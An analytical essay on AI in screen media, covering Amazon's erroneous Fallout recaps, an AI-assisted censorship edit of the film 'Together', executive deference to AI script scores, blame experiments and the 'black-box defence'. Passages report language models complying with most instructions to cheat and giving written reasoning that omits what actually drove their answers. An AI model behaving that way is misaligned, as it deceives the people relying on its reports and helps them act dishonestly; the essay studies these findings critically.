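In November 2025 Amazon began adding Video Recaps to some Prime Video series, including *Fallout*, *The Rig*, *Bosch* and *Upload*. The feature used AI to analyse a show's key plot points and turn them into a short video with clips and an AI voiceover (Alston, 2025, *Prime Video Pulls AI Show Recaps After Fans Spot Fallout Errors*). According to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Prime Video Quietly Removes AI-Generated Video Recaps Following Major Errors*, Amazon meant the recap to appear automatically on a show's page when a viewer moved on to a later season.

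A recap involves the same kind of judgment as script coverage, because both require selecting the few events that matter. Viewers caught simpler mistakes in the *Fallout* recap. The technology site Thurrott reports that the recap placed Cooper Howard's flashbacks in the 1950s, although they take place in 2077. It also got a key detail of the season's last episode wrong, describing Howard as giving Lucy, the lead character, the choice to "die or join him".

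The first mistake may have happened because *Fallout* imagines a future America that looks much like the 1950s, and a program that relied on the pictures could easily misdate them. People can see that the date is wrong without knowing the cause, but the recap's intended viewers were the most likely to believe it, since they had forgotten the first season or never seen it.

Amazon removed the recaps by 12 December, five days before the second season of *Fallout* began. Thurrott and Cord Cutters News both say the company did so quietly. The removal stopped the errors from reaching more viewers, but it didn't show whether anyone at Amazon had watched the video before publishing it.

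Someone who knew the show could have checked Amazon's recap in minutes, since there was only one recap of one season. Netflix, by contrast, can't ask an employee to approve every combination of member and image. If nobody watched the recap before it was published, the people who ran the feature chose to publish it unchecked. Three months later, Amazon's Albert Cheng was defending his "creator in the loop" model, but that model does little for viewers if creators' involvement ends once the streaming service has the finished series.

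### The altered wedding in *Together*

In Michael Shanks's Australian horror film *Together*, Dave Franco and Alison Brie play a couple whose bodies begin to fuse. One scene includes a videotape of a wedding between two men. In the version that the distributor Hishow released in China in September 2025, one groom's face had been replaced with a woman's. The scene is brief, but TheWrap's *Neon Pulls 'Together' From Chinese Theaters After Unauthorized Censorship* calls it key to the plot, because it is how Brie's character discovers something about someone the couple have met.

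TheWrap states that Hishow made the change with AI. Bloomberg's *China Film Edit Alters Gender of Gay Character Via Face Swap* (2025) says only that it "likely involved AI". An effects artist could have produced a similar result by older methods, though probably with more work.

Some people noticed the face swap at a screening on 12 September, according to PinkNews' *Horror film Together pulled from Chinese cinemas* (2025). Bloomberg reports that many others found out only when social media posts compared the scene with the original. Earlier censorship was often cruder. In 2018, according to Gay Times, the Chinese broadcaster Mango TV cut Ireland's performance from a Eurovision semi-final because it included two dancers of the same sex. Viewers may notice the gap left by a cut, but the face swap left none, and it misrepresented the story by showing a man marrying a woman where the filmmakers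 had shown two men.

Neon, the film's global distributor, said on 24 September that it did not approve of the "unauthorised edit" and had demanded that Hishow, the Chinese distributor, stop distributing it. Accounts differ on who took the film out of cinemas. TheWrap reported that Neon pulled it, while PinkNews reported that Hishow had cancelled the wide release a day before it was due to start, citing "changes in the distribution plan". Both could be true if Hishow cancelled the wide release and Neon then stopped the remaining screenings.

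Nobody could plausibly blame a model for this change. Face-swapping software turns one groom in a feature film into a woman only if somebody tells it to. Before the software ran, a person had made the editorial decision to make the couple heterosexual, so how the software generated the new face is irrelevant.

Neon holds Hishow responsible in its statement, but the statement doesn't establish whether Hishow acted on official instructions or made the change in advance to avoid trouble with the censors. A director's contractual control over the cut wouldn't establish this either. Hishow had not addressed the controversy when Gay Times reported on it, and the China Film Administration did not immediately respond to questions about the alteration.

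## When consulting a model becomes deferring to it

Whoever altered the wedding in *Together* knew what the scene should show and used software to produce it. In a development office, the reverse can happen, with a model supplying the judgment and an executive signing off on it.

Deference means adopting a model's judgment without forming one's own on the same question. People often defer on one question and judge another for themselves. An executive who reads a script, likes it and accepts a revenue forecast of $20m has deferred only about the money, which is reasonable if the forecaster is better at predicting revenue than she is. Deference becomes a problem when people let a forecast settle a question it wasn't about. The executive who asked for a PG-13 version of the hospital drama deferred on revenue, but the change also made the film gentler on the hospital, which nobody had decided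 it should be.

### Deference and its neighbours

Suppose AI script coverage gives a thriller 45 out of 100 and recommends rejecting it because the heroine is hard to like. An executive who reads the script and reaches the same conclusion has consulted the model, but if she rejects the script because of the score, she has deferred to it.

Delegation means deciding in advance how to handle many cases. The head of development might rule that every script the model scores below 50 goes back to its agent unread. Nobody then judges the individual scripts that the rule rejects. Rubber-stamping occurs when the company requires a person to approve each rejection and that person approves them all without looking. In practice the model's output determines which scripts are rejected, but the company's records show that an executive considered every one.

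Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, can lead people to defer to a model even when they are trying to judge for themselves. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the bias in 1999 with a simulated flying task in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. An executive using a model's script coverage could likewise overlook a plot hole because the coverage doesn't mention it, or cut a scene that worked when she read it because the coverage calls it slow.

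People don't always over-trust machines. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites evidence that people do so even when lives are at stake, but also evidence that some prefer a human even after seeing an algorithm outperform one. A model's score in a greenlight memo therefore doesn't show that anyone deferred to it.

### Questions for an executive

The easiest thing to check is whether the executive read the script, but if she didn't, that proves less than it seems to. Long before AI, executives rejected scripts they hadn't read because of the coverage. But they were deferring to a script reader who had formed a judgment. If a language model wrote the coverage, it's possible that nobody formed a judgment of the script.

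One way to tell whether someone has consulted a model about a script or deferred to it is to ask whether she can give her own reason for her decision. "The heroine drops the investigation halfway through and nothing explains why" counts if she noticed the problem herself, but "It scored 45" does not. AI coverage makes this harder to establish than a score alone would, because it supplies reasons that she can repeat. A colleague could check by asking about something the coverage leaves out, such as what she thought of the heroine's brother.

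Cary Fukunaga's account of *Maniac* shows the limits of asking whether someone deferred to a model. He restructured an episode he liked, so by the definition above he gave way to Netflix's data without deferring to it. That difference matters to the person making the decision, but the audience gets the same episode either way.

If a script reader nearly always agrees with the model, it could mean that she defers to it, or that both are good judges. To tell which, she would have to record her verdict before seeing the model's score. Suppose she did this for 100 scripts, disagreed with the model about 30, and then switched to its side on 28 of them. Her own reading would have very little effect on the final decisions. Without the earlier verdicts, anyone reviewing those decisions would see only that she agreed with the model on 98 of the 100 scripts.

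Even when an executive's decisions always match the forecasts, the executive may not be deferring to them, because the forecasts can be made to fit decisions already taken. Amy Pascal had already made up her mind when she proposed finding the numbers that would make a sequel work on paper. If her staff had found them, the file would have made it look as though she had followed a forecast.

A model's score should have some effect on a studio executive's decision about a script, or there would be no point in consulting the model. If a low score would send her back to the script to look for a problem, she is using it as evidence. She is deferring to the model if she would approve a script at 71 and reject the same pages at 63, without being able to point to anything on them as the reason. A studio could test whether the score affects decisions by giving several executives the same script and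 showing the score to only half of them.

The makers of *Come Together* do well on most of these questions. They had written the script and had their own reasons for not changing it. They may not have seriously consulted the service, since Zalipour describes the team as reluctant to engage with the reports. She also warns of "anticipatory compliance", in which filmmakers adapt their work in advance to what a model is likely to favour. The four questions would not help anyone detect this, because the executive may read the script carefully and judge it for herself after the writer has already cut whatever he thought would score badly.

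### Why an executive might prefer the score

In a 2019 study of public administrators, Florian Artinger, Sabine Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but picks another because it protects the manager if things go wrong.

A forecast can leave an executive choosing between the film she thinks is more likely to succeed and the one that is safer for her job. Suppose she gives film A a 50% chance of succeeding and film B a 40% chance, but the model favours B. If she backs A and it fails, she has a 40% chance of losing her job. If she backs B and it fails, the chance is only 10%, because she can point to the forecast.

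| | Chance of failure | Chance of dismissal if it fails | Overall risk to her job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A, against the model | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Film B, with the model | 60% | 10% | 6% |

She picks B, the film she thinks is worse. She formed her own judgment, so this isn't strictly deference either. But an executive who knows she will follow the score anyway has little reason to spend an evening reading the script, so defensive decisions are likely to turn into deference over time.

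The invented figures assume that people forgive a failure more readily if the person responsible was following advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested that assumption. Decision-makers could keep 100 points and leave a charity with nothing, or keep 60 and give it 40. Some of them first read advice, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4, that urged one choice or the other. Then 633 Americans judged them. Each judge could spend up to 20 of their own points, which were worth real money, and every point spent took three from the decision-maker.

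| Advice received before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Advice to be selfish | 4.34 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.12 |

Judges punished selfish people somewhat less if they had followed bad advice, and more if they had ignored good advice. The source of the advice made no difference to the punishment. Selfish people who had followed selfish advice lost 4.35 points when it came from a person and 4.33 when it came from the AI. The judges even punished generous people slightly more if they had ignored a human adviser's suggestion to be selfish, at 2.24 points against 1.92 for those with no advice. The effect is small but uncomfortable for an executive considering overruling a forecast for good reasons.

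On this evidence, a model's score protects an executive from blame about as much as a script reader's report would. It may offer less protection, because the judges considered selfish people more responsible when their advice had come from an AI, although they didn't punish them more. Leib and colleagues also cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms. A studio head whose only aim was to shift blame would therefore do better to hire a consultant, but scores are cheaper and the studio can get one for every script.

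Data can also expose the people who use it. Tobias Queisser recalls one unnamed person remarking in 2018 that nobody at one studio wanted more transparency, apparently for this reason. He now writes in TheWrap that this fear "has mostly faded" and that inertia remains. He also quotes a senior executive at a major studio on how her company adopts new tools: "Nobody mandates anything from the top. It's down to the individual user."

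Making the software optional weakens the case for data as a check on executives. An executive can run a forecast for a project she doubts and skip it for one she loves, or run it, dislike the answer and leave it out of the memo. The studio could use forecasts to check her judgment only if it ran them on every project and kept the results.

### Experiments on blame

Leib and colleagues studied people who took advice and then chose for themselves. Other researchers have studied people who hand the choice to a machine or share it with one.

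In the largest of these studies, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked participants to report ten private die rolls, paying them from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a program to do it. The instructions took one of three forms: a rule setting what to report for each number, a choice of example data to train the program on, or a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The researchers ran the experiment with 597 people and then again with 801, who could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar.

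| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting the dial | About 15% |

A participant who wanted to cheat by writing rules had to tell the program to report a 6 when the die showed a 2, while one using the dial only had to ask for profit. A producer who tells a model to find the most lucrative version of the hospital drama is in a similar position to the dial user, since he can truthfully say afterwards that he never asked for the hospital to be made kinder.

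Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human agents. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for the dice game, they didn't ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. But human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models followed about 95% of them in the dice game and about 60% in a second game about tax. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A studio that wanted coverage to justify a rejection it had already decided on might therefore meet more resistance from a script reader than from a chatbot.

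In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less. People chose for themselves whether to use the AI, so those who did may already have been planning to give less. But people with a generous disposition were more likely than selfish ones to use it, which counts against that explanation. Tontrup and Sprigman think generous people have more guilt to offload.

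Not every experiment finds that people feel less guilty when they share a decision with a machine. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), 399 participants played a game in which a decision-maker could take 6 units and leave another player 1, or give everyone 5. Some decided alone, and others decided jointly with a person or a computer. In joint decisions, the unequal split went through only if both chose it. The computer chose the unequal split as often as people had in an earlier round.

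People who decided alone felt more responsible for the outcome than those who shared the decision with a person, by 14 points on a 100-point scale. Replacing the human partner with a computer did not significantly change how responsible or guilty people felt, or how often they were selfish. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), an earlier conference version, had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, so the result may depend on the comparison or measure chosen.

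Feier and colleagues studied how people treat someone who delegates. Their 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles, then decided whether to base a third person's payment on their own answers or on a substitute's. For some, the substitute was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm with the same error rate. The third person could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away.

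When the result was bad, people who had relied on the algorithm received €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for people in the same group who had relied on their own work. Relying on another human brought no significant benefit (€0.83 against €0.73). People who delegated to the algorithm also received no less credit for good results. An executive who relied on an algorithm could therefore shift some of the blame for a failure onto the software without losing praise for a success.

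That finding is weaker than it looks. Feier and colleagues compared delegators with non-delegators within each group and found a significant difference in only one group. The claim about machines requires a direct test of whether the machine's advantage was larger than the human's, and they don't report one. Participants also didn't exploit that advantage, since the gap between the 56% who delegated to the algorithm and the 46% who delegated to a person could easily be due to chance.

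### From the laboratory to the studio

These games involved very small sums. Nobody in the dice experiment could earn more than 60 cents from the rolls, and the leniency that Feier and colleagues measured was worth 44 cents. The players were also strangers who would never deal with each other again, whereas a studio head's reputation affects her future jobs. Studio heads therefore probably find it harder than laboratory players to escape blame by citing a score, as the press reports on *Digger* suggest.

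Other differences work in the opposite direction. A die shows a definite number, so anyone who sees both the roll and the report knows whether someone lied. No one can check in the same way whether a thriller's heroine should have been easier to like, and an executive who deferred to a model on the point can always claim to have agreed with it. Kirchkamp and Strobel also told their participants how the computer would behave. They deliberately left the unpredictability of complex systems, which the black-box defence depends on, for later research.

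Professional rules may matter more than any of this. Leib and colleagues begin with an American lawyer who relied on AI tools and submitted court documents containing false information. A judge recommended a fine of $15,000, and other lawyers have paid $1,000 or more for similar conduct. Lawyers have a duty to check what they file, so the software's error doesn't excuse them. No comparable rule obliges a development executive to read a script before rejecting it. The experiments are good evidence that taking advice changes how people assign blame, but they can't show how much protection a score would give a particular executive.

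### When the person in the loop can't do the job

The usual remedy for deference is to require a person to review the model's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They are poor at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and they often override it when it is right. Some of the rules apply only to decisions made with no human involvement, so an agency can avoid them by adding an official who merely approves the output.

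Green's more serious charge is that these rules do harm by making a doubtful system look safe and letting the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to show, before adopting a system, that people can perform the oversight.

His evidence comes from government, where a caseworker may have minutes for each file. That is much closer to the first reading of scripts than to the work of a greenlight committee, which has weeks. The producer in The Ankler who uses AI coverage to save time must be handling about 500 scripts a year, by his own figures. Reading them all to check the coverage would take up the time he bought the software to save. A company in his position can have most of the saving or a real check on every script, but not both, and it has a commercial reason to claim both. Promises of a "human in the loop" or a "creator in the loop" don't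 specify how much time that person gets.

Deference lets a powerful person escape blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the reverse, which she calls a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a situation that years of automated flying had barely prepared them for.

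At a streaming service, that person might be a coordinator with ten minutes to approve a dozen AI-generated recaps. If one of them misstates the plot, her name is on the approval. She could not have watched the series in that time, and she may not have had the authority to delay the release. The manager who set the ten-minute limit could have prevented the error but had a reason not to. The questions about deference would identify only the coordinator as responsible, so anyone using them should also ask who decided how much time and discretion she had.

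The public doesn't always blame the human closest to an algorithm's decision. Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people found less fault with humans who were monitoring an AI than with humans working without one. Research on news suggests that people blame a familiar name, regardless of how much control its owner had. The EBU (2025), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, tested AI assistants that answer questions about the news and found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. Google's Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its responses. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the BBC found that people in every age group held the news source cited in an AI summary at least partly responsible for its errors, although the source hadn't written, approved or even seen the summary.

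Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* surveyed 2,000 British adults in April and May 2025 and found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern the technology, but that people still held media brands directly responsible when they used AI themselves. The questions were about media in general, not a particular film or show. Still, if viewers blame a broadcaster for a chatbot's summary of its reporting, they are unlikely to excuse a streaming service for a recap that it commissioned and published under its own name.

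## The black-box defence, premise by premise

Suppose the drama about a hospital that covers up a patient's death is nearly finished. In the writer's ending, an inquiry clears the hospital, and the nurse who reported the death loses her job. A studio executive uses a program to score this ending against a gentler one, in which the hospital's chief executive confesses and the nurse keeps her job. The gentler ending scores higher, so she tells the director to shoot it, and the film is released with that ending. A patients' group complains that the film makes hospitals look far more willing to admit mistakes than they are, and asks who decided to end it that way.

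The executive could reply with the black-box defence:

1. The film ends as it does because of a model's judgment.
2. Nobody could know why the model judged as it did.
3. A person answers only for what he controlled and could understand.
4. So no person answers for the ending.

The argument shifts from the score in step 2 to the ending in step 4. Even if nobody can explain why the program gave one ending 71 and the other 63, everyone involved knows that the film has the gentler ending because the executive wanted the higher score.

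That reason won't satisfy the patients' group, though. They want to know why anybody would prefer a confession, and they can't learn that from a number nobody can explain.

### Who chose the ending

The first premise is true if it means only that the film would have ended differently without the model. But the defence works only if the model's output alone determined the ending, and in this case people made several choices that led to it.

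The studio chose to use the program. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* describes how people usually assign responsibility for a machine. The manual sets out what the machine will do, and whoever operates it on those terms accepts responsibility for the consequences. If a candle burns a house down, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons: if the makers have told buyers that a weapon may hit the wrong target, the buyers take on that risk when they use it. A studio whose supplier has said that its software doesn't make decisions is in much the same position.

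Somebody also chose what the model should predict. Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) stress that people set an AI system's goals and then translate them into something a computer can measure. They cite a program that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers had treated high spending as a sign of high need, but American hospitals spend less on Black patients. As a result, the program recommended healthier white patients ahead of Black patients with greater medical needs, which could happen without the designers mentioning race.

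The same choice could decide the ending of the hospital drama. Suppose the studio can ask for any of three forecasts:

| What the model predicts | Writer's ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Opening weekend takings | $11m | $12m |
| Viewers who would recommend the film | 64% | 55% |
| Subscribers who would watch to the end | 71% | 78% |

Choosing the second forecast leads to the writer's ending, and choosing either of the others leads to the confession. None of the three measures how hospitals behave after a patient dies. The program also compared only the endings people had written for it, so it could not have recommended, for example, one in which the inquiry reaches no conclusion.

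Finally, the executive acted on the result, which meant deciding that a $1m difference justified a new ending, although studio forecasts are often off by far more than that. She could have decided that the film's portrayal of hospitals mattered more than $1m.

The premise is more plausible when no employee sees the output before the audience does, as with the *Like Father* image that Stacia Brown saw. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody at Netflix picked it for her, so nobody can explain that choice. But the staff can explain why they let a program pick the images.

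### Secrecy, expertise, complexity and missing records

When people claim that nobody could know why an algorithm made a decision, somebody often does know, or could have known. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the expertise to understand them, and some calculations are too complex for anyone to follow. In a studio, the problem is often simply that nobody kept the records.

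| Why the reasons are unavailable | At the studio | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The vendor won't reveal how it calculates the score | A contract or a court order |
| Lack of expertise | The executive can't follow the vendor's technical report | A specialist who can |
| Complexity | Millions of learned numbers combine to produce the score | Tests of how the model behaves |
| Missing records | Nobody saved the draft, the settings or the version of the program | Very little after the event |

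Only complexity comes close to supporting the second premise. When the vendor keeps information secret, it still has that information, and the studio has agreed not to ask for it. If records are missing, somebody could have kept them. Chesterman (2020) likewise argues in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that courts and experts can deal with secrecy and technical difficulty, and treats systems that nobody can explain as a separate problem.

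His main example involves secrecy. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years, citing a program called COMPAS that rated his risk of reoffending. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could find out how COMPAS calculated the scores, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. But the judge gave the score as one of his reasons, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and didn't claim that COMPAS had passed the sentence. Loomis could also appeal the sentence.

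Many supposed black boxes are also fairly simple. According to Foryciarz and colleagues, many systems notorious for bias used interpretable techniques, and their designers escaped scrutiny because journalists described simple and complex systems in the same way. The Wharton box-office model shows how complexity can vary. Anyone can follow one of its decision trees from the top. An average of 1,000 trees is much harder to follow, but a specialist can still inspect every one.

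Sometimes an organisation withholds documents that have little to do with the technology. The European Commission funded iBorderCtrl, a project that claimed to detect lies at the EU's borders. When Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for documents including its ethics assessment, the authorities refused, saying the ethics report was commercial information. Foryciarz and colleagues also point out that nobody had given a technical reason why outsiders could not inspect the software.

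A calculation that is too complex to follow is a bigger problem for some decisions than for others. Chesterman notes that the programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, couldn't explain its strategies, and that doctors use drugs that work for unknown reasons if trials show good results. Courts are different, because a judge's reasons are part of what makes a judgment legitimate. A revenue forecast, like a drug, can be judged by results, since a studio can compare it with a film's takings. But the patients' group isn't disputing the forecast, and strong takings would not show that the film was fair to the people who complain about hospitals.

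### What explanation methods can recover

Specialists have several ways of investigating a model that is too complex to read, and each recovers something different.

One method, feature attribution, divides a forecast among the facts that went into it. Suppose a model gives these forecasts for the hospital drama:

| | Without a star | With a star |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's ending | $10m | $20m |
| Gentler ending | $12m | $30m |

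The studio has hired a star, so the gentler ending brings the forecast to $30m, which is $20m more than the $10m starting point. How much of that is due to the ending? A common technique, the Shapley value, adds the features in every possible order and averages the effect of each. If the ending changes first, it adds $2m, and if the star comes first, it adds $10m:

credit for the ending = ½ × [(12 − 10) + (30 − 20)] = $6m

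The star is credited with the other $14m. This is a consistent way to divide the total, but an executive could easily misread it. With the star in place, going back to the writer's ending would lower the forecast by $10m, not $6m, because the $6m is an average of the effect of changing the ending with the star and without.

She can answer her question more directly with a changed-input test, in which she runs the script again with only the ending replaced and compares the results. She doesn't need the vendor's secrets for this, and she can test other changes the same way. If the score falls when the nurse comes from Lagos instead of Leeds, the program is responding to where the nurse comes from, which nobody at the studio would want to defend.

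Language models can give different scores to the same pages, so she would have to run each version many times. If the writer's ending scored anywhere from 60 to 68 on repeated runs, a single 63 would mean little. A new ending also has different sentences and a different length, which may also affect the score. She could check by having someone write the same events in other words. Even a careful test shows only that the ending affects the score, not why it does or whether real audiences would react the same way.

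The easiest method is to ask a language model for its reasons, and AI coverage usually includes them anyway. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it got there, it described a different method, adding the ones and carrying the 1 as children learn to do at school.

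Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this more widely in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not apply to current products. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that written reasoning was much more informative when a model couldn't use the hint without working through it step by step. This is less reassuring for script coverage, because a model can score a script out of 100 without any written working.

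Unfaithful reasons can still be useful. If the coverage includes the criticism that nothing prepares the audience for the nurse's defeat, the executive can read the script and check whether that is true. If she agrees, she can give it to the patients' group as her own reason. But she can't offer it as proof of what produced the score, because the program might have marked the script down for the nurse's nationality and then produced a sensible paragraph about pacing. That is a good reason to run the changed-input test as well.

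### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

The third premise has the most support from philosophers. In 2004 Matthias argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory can violate both conditions. One of his examples is a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Matthias called such cases a responsibility gap because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

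The gentler ending does not fit this description well. The lift kept the executive waiting before anyone could intervene, whereas a score has no effect until someone acts on it. Matthias also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer, and rejects the suggestion that an expert should check each result, because the program is meant for places without a senior pathologist. A studio choosing an ending has plenty of experts, and the studio executive should be one of them. A filter that sorts a thousand scripts is closer to the diagnostic program, since reading them all would defeat the filter's purpose. The posters are closer still, because Netflix's program learns from its members while it runs.

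The excuse also weakens once someone complains. Netflix's engineers may not have foreseen a racial pattern in the artwork, but after Brown's complaint they had a reason to look for one.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who couldn't predict the decision, or the commander, who didn't control it. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Since somebody must be able to answer for deaths in war, he concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. An executive who borrows his argument as an excuse has to accept that conclusion too. If nobody can answer for what a program does to a film, that is a reason not to let the program do it. The reason is weaker in cinema, where the stakes are much lower, but it still counts against using the program.

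Sparrow also partly supports the defence, because he thinks a version of the problem remains when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an icon that a computer has labelled hostile, and if the label is wrong, it is hard to blame the pilot alone. The coordinator with ten minutes to approve a dozen recaps is in a similar position. The executive who changed the ending is not, because she had both endings and time to watch them.

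Other philosophers reject the third premise outright. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that someone can be answerable without being at fault, as long as they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. The account can be short, and it doesn't require a technical explanation of the accident.

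Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this as genuine responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, says the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgment. On that view, the executive is in a weaker position than the driver, since her decision to follow the score does reflect her judgment. Kiener's own test might excuse her more easily. She caused the change, but it isn't obvious that a studio has an obligation to guard against giving audiences an overly positive idea of hospitals. It would have such an obligation if the film showed a real nurse committing a crime.

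The defence also treats responsibility as a single thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into four, each of which can go missing separately:

| Type of responsibility | What it requires | In the case of the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Perhaps nobody deserves any |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | The executive can explain why she used the score |
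| Public accountability | Public officials explaining themselves to a public forum | Doesn't apply to a private studio |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm beforehand | Someone could have asked how the film portrayed hospitals |

The third premise is most convincing for culpability. It would be harsh to blame the executive for a racial bias in the program that no reasonable test would have found. But the patients' group asked for an explanation, which a person can owe without deserving blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the idea of a responsibility gap defective and splits it into gaps in knowledge and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful here because the executive controlled the ending without understanding the score, while the coordinator may have known that the recaps were unreliable but had no power to delay them.

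### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. He called this the problem of many hands. He wanted to judge people individually by what they contributed, rather than automatically blaming the person at the top or blaming everyone equally. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in 1996. She also warned that people would use the computer as a scapegoat, and that companies would claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

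Several people contributed to the gentler ending. The vendor's engineers chose the training films, an analyst at the studio chose the forecast, a writer supplied the alternative, and the executive ordered the reshoot. The analyst could say that she only ran the numbers, and the writer that he only did as he was told. Each would be telling the truth about one part of the decision. But each person still controlled part of it, and the executive could have stopped the change at any point.

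Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that such gaps are older than machine learning, because bureaucracies and companies can produce them without any software. They think AI makes them worse by adding people to the chain and making part of the process harder to explain. Kiener concludes that if answering for a failure requires only a causal role and an obligation to guard against harm, a failure involving AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few.

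In practice the two can feel the same to the person complaining. If six people at two companies each owe the patients' group part of an answer, the group may spend months collecting the parts. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes sharing responsibility as a solution in medicine. In a studio, sharing responsibility without naming anyone would lead to the same complaint Tobias Queisser made about greenlighting, that no one is responsible because everyone is.

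*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. An executive who says "the ending was my decision" helps the patients' group, whether or not the statement makes her responsible in a philosophical sense. But she can decline to say it, so an arrangement that relies on people volunteering will work least well when the film has caused serious trouble.

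### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for what the weapons do. If so, an executive who commissions, configures and can overrule a scoring program has more than enough control. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but doesn't think they should trouble us much. For most films, he may well be right. Nobody needs to be held responsible for a slightly dull ending, and a company can compensate someone it has harmed without first finding a guilty employee.

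Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare the problem to a bridge collapse. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes people already agree on what reasonable precautions are. Engineers have standards for bridges, but it is far from clear that AI can have the same kind. The film business has no agreed standard for how carefully someone should check an AI-generated recap or a score that leads to a new ending, so it is hard to tell whether a studio was careless or unlucky when something goes wrong.

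John Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and making them is a heavy burden. Letting a machine choose can spare people some of it. One can see the appeal for a doctor with two dying patients and one bed, but it is harder to see how this helps an executive choosing between two endings, since dropping either one does not in itself wrong anyone. Deciding what a story should be about is also a large part of the job, and most people in film would probably be sorry to lose it.

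In 2023 David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl made a different argument: decision-makers owe some of the people affected by their decisions due consideration, which means attending to the facts that bear on their case and giving them proper weight. A lender who rejects an applicant because of an unexplained score can't be sure she has done that, even if the score is usually accurate. The complaint is about how she treated the applicant, so a more accurate program would not necessarily resolve it.

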